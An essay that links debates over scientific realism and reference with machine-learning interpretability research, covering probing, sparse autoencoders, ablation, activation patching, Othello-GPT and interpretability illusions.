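Hardin and Rosenberg (*In Defense of Convergent Realism*, 1982) suggested two ways realists could keep the explanation. They could say that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer, or they could adopt a theory of reference on which the terms of successful old theories did refer.

Hardin and Rosenberg used Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance to argue that a theory can be close to the truth even if its terms don't refer. In their view, nothing in modern biology is like the gene as Mendel understood it, but his theory is still close to the truth. If they are right, approximate truth doesn't require reference, so reference can't be linked to success through approximate truth either.

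Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, replied that this gives up the inference realists were trying to defend, from the success of modern biology to the existence of the things it describes. If Mendel's theory succeeded even though its terms didn't refer, that inference is unreliable, and Hardin and Rosenberg have no right to use modern biology to decide what Mendel's terms referred to.

Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, thinks this reply may miss the point. Hardin and Rosenberg need only show that if modern genetics is true, then Mendel's theory was both approximately true and non-referring. But the same strategy helps with few of the theories on Laudan's list. If modern science is true, the phlogiston and caloric theories were not even approximately true.

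One suggestion is that a term refers to whatever plays the causal role its users had in mind. Physicists once thought that the ether carried light, and they now give much of that role to the electromagnetic field. So on this view, "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along.

The suggestion resembles the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains that, on this theory, "electricity" refers to whatever caused the effects the word was introduced to explain. Rival theories of electricity can therefore be about the same thing even if they describe it very differently.

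Laudan objects that this makes reference far too easy. Aristotle, Descartes and Newton all tried to explain why heavy bodies fall. Aristotle said that they seek their natural place, Descartes attributed their fall to whirling vortices of matter, and Newton attributed it to gravitational attraction. If a shared causal role were enough for reference, Aristotle and Descartes would have been referring to gravitational attraction, an idea that was foreign to both.

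This way of rescuing the reference of old terms has a more general problem. If people can refer to a thing while being wrong about almost everything except that it causes certain effects, their success in referring does little to explain why their predictions were right. Stanford adds that if the terms of past theories referred even though the theories were badly wrong, we could accept that our current terms refer and still have no reason to trust our theories' claims about the things they refer to.

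### Credit for the parts that do the work

Other realists gave up defending whole theories. *The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich, 1998) discusses Philip Kitcher's version, which separates two kinds of posits (things that a theory assumes to exist). *Working posits* appear in the reasoning that scientists use to solve problems and make predictions. *Presuppositional posits* apparently have to exist if that reasoning is to be true, but play little or no part in it. Kitcher counts light waves as a working posit of nineteenth-century optics and the ether as a presuppositional one. He thinks Laudan's history should make us suspicious of presuppositional posits but not of theoretical posits in general.

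Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, begins by shortening Laudan's list. He counts a theory as successful only if it predicts something that its authors did not use to construct it, which can be a fact people already knew. Newton's theory, for example, accounted for the tides, which were long familiar, but he did not build it around them. Psillos also requires that the science be mature, with a settled body of background beliefs that guide new theories. The humoral theory of medicine and the crystalline spheres fail these tests, but he admits that caloric and the optical ether pass, so shortening the list isn't enough.

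He therefore adopts a strategy he calls *divide et impera*, or divide and rule. When scientists abandon a theory, they don't have to reject every part of it. If they still accept the parts that produced its successes, those successes are no evidence that false claims about nature predict well. Realists can then explain the old theory's success by the truth of those parts.

The bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow is a good test case. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from that centre, so light waves that pass the edge together arrive there in step and reinforce each other. This reasoning depends on light travelling in waves that can add up or cancel out, an idea physicists still use, but it doesn't require an ether.

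But not all realists agree with Kitcher that the ether was idle. Stanford reports that Psillos thinks the ether did contribute to the success of nineteenth-century theories, including Fresnel's, and that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. To avoid making reference too easy, Psillos requires that the field fit the *core causal description* of the ether, which includes only the properties a thing must have to play the ether's causal role. He leaves the ether's mechanical properties out of this description.

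### Working posits in hindsight

Stanford's main objection is that realists can tell which posits did the work only because they know which ones survived. The scientists who used the theories often judged differently:

- James Clerk Maxwell argued that energy travelling from one body to another must be somewhere in between, and that only a material medium could contain it. He thus put into the core description of the ether the very property that Psillos leaves out.
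- August Weismann argued in 1892 that different cells in a body must contain different hereditary material, because otherwise they could not develop differently. Biologists now think that nearly all the cells in a body have the same genes and differ in which of them are active.
- Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of the effects of heat without a real, material fluid that pushes the particles of bodies apart.

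Each of the three men regarded something as indispensable that later scientists did without. Stanford argues that if leading scientists were so unreliable about their own theories, we have no reason to trust our judgement about which parts of current theories we can safely believe. In an earlier paper, *No Refuge for Realism* (2002), Stanford demanded a criterion that scientists could apply to a theory while it is still in use. He argued that Kitcher's criterion would make every theoretical posit idle, and that the histories of the ether and caloric refute the one Psillos proposed.

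This objection is strong against anyone who wants to know which parts of today's science to believe, but weaker against attempts to explain a past success. A doctor may learn what killed a patient only at the autopsy, and the delay doesn't make the explanation worse. Likewise, the wave behaviour of light can explain why Fresnel's theory predicted the bright spot, even if nobody in Fresnel's time could have known that this was the part that mattered.

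If realists use hindsight to decide which parts of old theories were "working", counting only the parts still accepted, then their claim that the working parts have survived is true by definition and explains nothing. A better test is to remove a posit and see whether the prediction still follows. Realists can do this without knowing whether later scientists kept the posit.

Maxwell's mistake shows why the test is hard to apply. He believed that energy could not travel through space without a medium, so a theory of light without an ether would have seemed incoherent to him. Only later physics showed that the rest of the theory made sense without the ether.

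### What if the theory of reference is wrong?

Besides appealing to working posits, Kitcher argues that people who held abandoned theories often referred to real things and said true things about them. Joseph Priestley believed that burning things emit a substance called phlogiston, and he used the name "dephlogisticated air" for the gas we call oxygen. When he meant air with the phlogiston removed, Kitcher says, the name referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. When he meant the gas that he and his mice had breathed in an experiment, it referred to oxygen. So if Priestley said of that gas, "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air", he said something true.

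Bishop and Stich call this kind of argument a *flight to reference*. A philosopher adopts a theory of what reference is, uses it to show that some term refers, and then draws a conclusion about truth or existence. To get from reference to truth, Kitcher needs a principle like this:

"a is F" is true if and only if there is some x such that "a" refers to x and x is F.

Bishop and Stich accept the principle and agree that a relation between words and things must satisfy it to count as reference. But they object that Kitcher never shows that the relation he describes satisfies it. Other philosophers have proposed other relations, and some of these would not make Priestley's sentence true. At most one of the competing relations can satisfy the principle in every case. Without a reason to think that it is Kitcher's, we can't conclude that Priestley's sentence was true.

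They illustrate the danger with a dispute about whether beliefs exist. Suppose our everyday theory of the mind is badly mistaken. If "belief" can refer only to something with most of the properties that theory describes, there are no beliefs. But if it refers to whatever inner state is causally connected in the right way with our use of the word, beliefs may well exist. Philosophers have argued for both conclusions in this way. They could agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether beliefs exist, because they have different theories of reference.

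Philosophers also disagree about whether Mendel's term for genes referred to anything. Putnam holds that it refers to the genes of modern molecular biology, whereas Hardin and Rosenberg say that nothing like Mendel's genes exists. Weber, in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, argues that the reference of "gene" has changed since the classical period of genetics. These disagreements don't affect how well Mendel's laws predict the traits of pea plants. An explanation of the laws' success that depends on whether "gene" referred is therefore only as secure as the theory of reference it assumes.

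### What reference contributes

Old theories seem to have owed some of their success to relations that they described correctly, whatever they said about the things related. Henri Poincaré made this point in 1900 with another part of Fresnel's theory, the equations relating the amplitude of reflected light to the amplitude of the light that strikes a surface. The same equations, and so the same predictions, follow from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, where they have a very different interpretation. Fresnel had described a motion in the ether, Poincaré said, and physicists now called it an electric current.

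A formula can also predict correctly when the account behind it is mostly wrong. Francis Galton believed that we inherit material directly from all our ancestors, in fixed shares. On each side of the family, the parental generation contributes a quarter, the grandparental generation an eighth, and so on:

1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2

As Stanford notes, Galton's law still gives correct averages for continuously varying traits, such as height, in a freely interbreeding population that is not under selection. Mendelian genetics gives the same averages, but modern geneticists do not regard Galton's fractions as a basic fact about how inheritance works. So a different theory has to explain why his fractions produced the right averages.

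A theory can therefore predict successfully without a true account of the underlying things. But if it succeeds because it got something right about them, its terms must refer to them, because nothing can be true of light unless light exists. According to the realist explanation in Putnam's *Realism and Reason*, language helps us reach our goals because speakers construct a symbolic representation of their environment. Such a representation has to do more than refer to real things. A railway map may name every station correctly and still send travellers the wrong way because it shows the wrong connections.

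The particle theory of light and Fresnel's wave theory both referred to light, but only the wave theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of a shadow. Their shared reference to light cannot explain this difference. Fresnel's theory made the correct prediction because it accurately described light as a wave that can reinforce or cancel itself.

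## Can a model track the right concepts and still fail?

A model can track exactly the concepts that determine the right answer and still give the wrong one, because its output also depends on how the readout uses its features. A made-up rain forecaster shows how badly such a model can perform.

The forecaster has two features. The first, x, is 1 when the pressure is falling and 0 otherwise. The second, y, is 1 when the humidity is high and 0 otherwise. Both are correct every day. All four combinations are equally common, and it rains only when the pressure is falling and the humidity is high. The readout computes a score from x and y and forecasts rain if the score is positive. The table gives the forecasts of three possible readouts.

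| Pressure falling | Humidity high | Actual weather | Requires both: x + y − 1.5 | Uses only the first: x − 0.5 | Reversed signs: 1.5 − x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | rain | rain | rain | dry |
| yes | no | dry | dry | rain | rain |
| no | yes | dry | dry | dry | rain |
| no | no | dry | dry | dry | rain |
| **Accuracy** | | | 100% | 75% | 0% |

A probe for either concept scores 100% on all three networks, because the networks have the same features and differ only in what they compute from them. Even the 75% score is no better than a network would get by always forecasting dry weather, since it rains on one day in four. The reversed network resembles the false theories in Laudan's argument from negation, which have the same referring terms as the true statements they deny.

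A probe trained to predict rain itself would also score 100% on all three networks. From labelled days, it could learn that rain falls when x + y is above 1.5. But the probe would be a new readout that the researcher built outside the network, so its score would show that a good readout is possible without showing that the network has one.

Training would normally correct a reversed readout, because it adjusts the readout along with the features. The example therefore shows only that tracking doesn't guarantee success. Researchers have to look at real networks to find out how closely tracking and success go together in practice.

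### Features in untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights and can't make useful predictions, but researchers can still search it for features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with copies saved before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

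Sparse autoencoders were trained on every version, and a language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. This model then received texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether the feature fired on those tokens. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores overlapped.

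Many of the features in the random networks tracked single words. One fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. Random weights can produce such features because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time it appears. The label scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers for every occurrence of a word, which supports this explanation.

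Researchers have found similar features in image networks. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights of an image classifier and found units that responded selectively to the number of dots in a picture. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units selective for faces, and for 39 of the 1,000 kinds of object in a standard image collection. But *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* reports that units selective for faces, bodies and scenes appear only in trained networks. It counted a unit as selective for faces only if its response to faces exceeded its response to every other category by a very wide statistical margin (t > 7). Whether untrained networks contain such units may therefore depend partly on how strict the test is.

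### Do trained networks have better features?

A defender of feature-based explanations can reply that trained networks have more features that track concepts, or more abstract ones. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on the first token, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3.

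In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise this way. A feature that fires on a jumble of unrelated words also has high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. But only the trained models had features that both fired on many different tokens and had accurate labels. In the random models, labels got worse as features covered more tokens. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of chess-playing networks, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

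To support the reply properly, researchers would have to list concepts in advance, leaving out any that can be identified from a single word. They would then count how many of these concepts have a matching feature in a trained network and in one of the same design with random weights. They would have to use the same inputs, autoencoder design and standard for a match in both networks, and confirm the matches on new examples.

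Some tests randomise the autoencoder instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues did this with their partly frozen autoencoders, which performed about as well as fully trained ones on probing tasks (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing particular facts (0.73 against 0.72). *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found scores that better distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Two versions of a score that matches features to annotated concepts fell sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and another score fell almost to zero. Such scores would suit a comparison of trained and random networks, but passing this test shows only that they can detect a badly made autoencoder.

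Even if trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones, that wouldn't show that their features make them accurate. Training also improves the readout, and it may create features that contribute nothing to the output. To link a feature to accuracy, researchers need to experiment on the feature itself, such as by removing it and measuring what the network gets wrong.

### Properties the task does not need

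*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that trained networks can track properties that are useless for their task. The networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. From a training set of 392,702 pairs, the researchers selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained only on these pairs could not use tense to choose an answer, because tense never varied.

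They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences, half of them in the past tense. For one network design, the probe scored 82.8% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. They repeated the test with four network designs and with two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. Probes scored 72% to 83% on networks that didn't need the property for their training task, while guessing would score 50%.

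Much of this information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers for each word that the networks took from an earlier model. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the scores fell to between 61% and 71%, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not the property could help.

One weakness of the experiment is that a parser sorted the sentences, and its tense labels matched the original probing data only 89% of the time. Some present-tense pairs were probably included by mistake, so tense may have varied a little. A second experiment avoids this problem by using made-up strings. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, always after the first letter, so it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the c with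 accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task just as well but kept less information about the c, which suggests that networks may store useless information partly because they have spare capacity.

A high probe score for tense is therefore not evidence that tense explains a network's accuracy. Tense cannot be why the networks trained on past-tense pairs did better than guessing at their task.

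### Answers a model encodes but does not give

Sometimes the concept that a probe recovers is the correct answer itself. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied whether language models contain factual knowledge that their answers don't show. They took several candidate answers to a question, formed every pair of a correct and an incorrect one, and measured

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

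The score can come from the model's word probabilities, which an outside observer can see, or from its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some method using its activations gives a clearly higher K than every method using only the probabilities.

For example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and its probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs. A linear probe on its activations ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

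Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best outside method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The practical gain was smaller. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The comparison also favoured the probe because it had been trained on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, while the outside methods had not. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted whether an answer would be correct at most about 3 percentage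 points better than features of the question did. It also points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation.

Reports of larger gaps need careful reading. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a medical hazard. A probe separated the hazardous cases from the others with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Basu and colleagues call this a gap of 53 percentage points, but subtracting a detection rate from an AUC means little because they are different quantities. The 45% was also partly due to a flaw in the program thatChecked the replies for certain keywords, and an improved version raised the figure to 73%.

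The probe may also have had an easier task. A doctor wrote half of the descriptions for the study, and 66% of these contained hazards. The other half were real messages about patients, and only 6% of those contained hazards. A probe that detected only which half a text came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's score of 0.982 requires detecting more than that, but it doesn't show near-perfect knowledge of medical hazards.

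*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looked for unused knowledge without examining the models' internals. It tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as *encoding* a fact if it could supply the fact when given the original passage leading up to it. The model counted as *knowing* the fact if it could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

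GPT-5 and Gemini-3, which were among the strongest models when the study appeared, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they didn't write out their reasoning first. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. But the models also did much worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer than when they could pick it from a list, which suggests that they had stored the connection but could not always use it. When such models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

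### Where the answer gets lost

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a similar failure to the last step of the computation. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, and one change of meaning made the other half invalid. The model always answered YES, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe trained on arguments with other structures separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964.

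Part of that score came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed. But where the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one in different roles, removing the premises cut the score from 0.915 to 0.592. In these cases, at least, the activations carried information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

Most of this information also reached the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and when it has to choose between YES and NO, its answer depends on

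margin = score of YES − score of NO

The model answers YES if the margin is above zero. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, but it was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES. The rain forecaster would behave this way if its readout were x + y + 1, which is highest on rainy days but positive every day. When Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using arguments with other structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy almost as much, mainly by shifting the margins to centre on zero.

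A model that fails does not always represent the correct answer internally. When the same model had to work out where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, the probe reached an AUC of only 0.58, so a better readout could have recovered little. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

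One experiment produced a result like that of the readout with reversed signs. Villuri and colleagues asked a larger model, Qwen3-4B, to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't. With one ordering of the options, the margin in favour of B, the correct label for valid conclusions, had an AUC of 0.03, so it was nearly always higher for invalid conclusions than for valid ones. Moving the threshold could not fix this, because the model separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but gave them the wrong letters.

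## How can one show that a model relies on a feature?

To test whether the rain box relies on its barometer, one pushes the needle and checks whether the flag moves as it should. Researchers test a network similarly. They run it on an input up to some layer, alter the feature, run the remaining layers, and compare the new output with the old one. They can alter a feature in several ways, each of which can give a misleading result.

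### Removing a feature

*Ablation* switches a feature off. A researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the network performs. This takes seconds on a network, whereas it is very hard to run the same test on the working posits of a scientific theory.

If zeroing a feature lowers performance, the network probably relies on that feature, but the drop doesn't show what the feature represents. Take the rain forecaster whose readout is x + y − 1.5. Setting either the pressure feature x or the humidity feature y to 0 makes it forecast dry weather every day, so a researcher who had confused the two would still get the expected result. The drop may also be a side effect. If a neuron is never close to zero in normal use, zeroing it gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and they may fail for that reason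 alone.

Ablation can also miss a feature that the network uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions language models in which normally inactive components take over when an earlier component is ablated. The output then hardly changes, even though the model had been using the ablated component.

A concept may leave traces along several directions. *Amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes all the traces that a linear probe can find. The researcher trains a linear probe for the concept and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along its direction w:

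h′ = h − (w·h)w / ‖w‖²

With the earlier activations (2, 0, 3) and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the strength was 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 times the direction leaves (−0.16, 0, 0.12), which has a strength of 0. The researcher then trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Finally, the researcher runs the rest of the network on the reduced activations.

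Removing any directions does some damage, so a drop in accuracy after removing a feature's directions is evidence that the model relies on the feature only if removing the same number of random directions causes a smaller drop. Even then, the removed directions may have carried other concepts that are correlated with the target. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still be using a non-linear encoding of the concept that the linear probes could not find.

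### Selective features that hardly matter

Both methods soon showed that how well a feature tracks a concept can be a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted units of image classifiers one at a time. They found that a unit's selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responded to one class of image than to the others, did not reliably indicate how much accuracy fell without it. Elazar and colleagues similarly found that how well a probe recovered a linguistic property from the language model BERT did not predict how much BERT's word predictions suffered when they removed that property.

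Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for image classifiers and found a reason for it. Deleting a single unit barely changed overall accuracy but could badly damage accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity did help predict that damage. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, losing 50 percentage points of accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. Some of the selective units that seemed unimportant were therefore important for a few images.

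A model doesn't necessarily rely on a feature that scores highly for tracking a concept. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2-XL. Some neurons correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used the concept.

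### Replacing a feature

Instead of removing a feature, *activation patching* gives it the value it has on another input. Makelov and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher

1. runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations of one component;
2. runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but with the stored activations in place of that component's own;
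3. checks whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

To patch only a direction v of length 1, the researcher changes the strength of that feature and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

patched h = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Here the base is the input on which the model runs (the Colosseum), and the source is the input that supplies the new value (the Eiffel Tower). Patching disrupts the model less than ablation does because the new value is one that the feature actually takes on some input. But an output of "Paris" is weak evidence about any particular concept, because a component near the end of the network may already hold the answer, and patching it would also produce "Paris".

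*Interchange interventions* address this by comparing the network with an explicit algorithm that it might be following. The researcher swaps a feature between two runs of the network and makes the same swap in the algorithm. Suppose the forecaster's algorithm is "rain if the pressure is falling and the humidity is high". The base day has steady pressure and high humidity, and the source day has falling pressure and low humidity, so both days are dry. If the researcher copies only the pressure feature from the source to the base, the algorithm predicts rain. If the network also predicts rain, it can't have copied its answer from either day.

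The usual score is

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps on which network and algorithm agree ÷ all swaps

This score needs a baseline too. Swapping the humidity feature in the forecaster that uses only pressure never changes its forecast. The forecaster still agrees with the algorithm on 75% of swaps, because its unchanged forecast often matches the algorithm's.

The simplest method is *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. If adding the direction for "the pressure is falling" makes a forecast of rain more likely, that is evidence that the model relies on it. But a direction can change the output without tracking anything. Adding a very large multiple may also produce activations that never occur otherwise.

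### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these methods is on a network that plays Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the current colour of each disc, which may have changed many times.

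Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C4", without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. It had not just memorised games, because a new network trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

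They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a crow that sits outside a window, hears the moves of many Othello games and starts calling out legal ones. A grid of two kinds of seeds lies nearby and matches the current board. The crow might not use the seeds, but one could test whether it does by swapping a seed and listening to the next call.

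Li and colleagues did the equivalent by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise undo the edit. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and compared the two sets. Each illegal move among the predictions counted as two errors, because a legal move had been left out as well.

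| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a square, on boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, on boards that cannot occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding one direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding one direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible boards are especially good evidence. They could not have appeared in training, so the network could not have memorised which moves go with them.

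The last two rows come from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. "Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's, so recovering a disc's colour requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for colour never got above 75%. The new directions also made editing much simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could add a single direction at each layer instead of making many small adjustments guided by a probe.

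Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout and had very similar board features. But a model can learn the layout without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network encodes the board linearly, so a probe would find it there, but that only deeper networks use it to predict moves.

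Othello-GPT doesn't always need the whole board either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's legal moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these late positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, and showing that it relies on the board doesn't rule out the others.

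A chess model may also rely on a feature more in some positions than in others. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess engine Leela represents the best future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its output in certain positions.

### How Othello-GPT computes the board

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that Othello-GPT combines many local rules. The network can't directly replay the game move by move, flipping discs as it goes, because it has only eight layers and a game may last 60 moves. One of the local rules is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule makes mistakes when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers correct them.

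The model also seems to use local rules to work out legal moves from the board. The interim report identified 610 neurons that each detect patterns making one particular move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Ablating such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of that move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other squares. In the last layer, ablating them raised it by 15 points. Neurons there respond to the same kind of pattern, so their activity alone would have suggested that they promote the move, but they lower its probability, perhaps to keep the probabilities of all legal moves equal.

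Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a short decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from a few yes-or-no facts about the board. The tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

Singh and colleagues' ablation experiment had a particularly good control. A move may be legal because of a diagonal line or a different one. They switched off the neurons for one such pattern and compared target positions, where that pattern made the move legal, with control positions, where another did. General damage to the network should have affected both about equally. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target positions but only 0.76% of the control positions.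 So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But the probability stayed above a tenth of its original value in about two thirds of the target positions, so other parts of the network must also support these moves.

It isn't clear whether all this amounts to a "bag of heuristics." A commenter on the interim report points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a computer performed them all at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules, even though a short program had generated them. The edits show that the network uses a board, but not whether its rules have such a short description.

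### Effects that the intervention creates

Li and colleagues searched for activations from which their probe would decode a different board. Other methods search directly for an intervention that changes the model's output. *Distributed alignment search* trains a direction, or a set of directions, so that swapping the activations along it between runs produces the outputs that a proposed algorithm would produce. Such a search may find a direction that changes the output as intended even though the network never uses it in normal runs.

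Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

So the output always equals x. The third unit carries x to the output. The first also tracks x but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

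| What the researcher replaces | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 3, −2, 1 | −3 |
| All three units | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, with the second, which is normally dormant. Patching along this direction works as well as patching the third unit, because it transfers the difference in the first unit to the second, which then affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

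Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". One clue it uses is which name comes first. They searched one block of the network for a direction that carried this clue, then patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation, the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%. In another place, where earlier work suggested that the model carries the clue, the direction they found had an effect of 140.7%, and 127.5% without its disconnected part.

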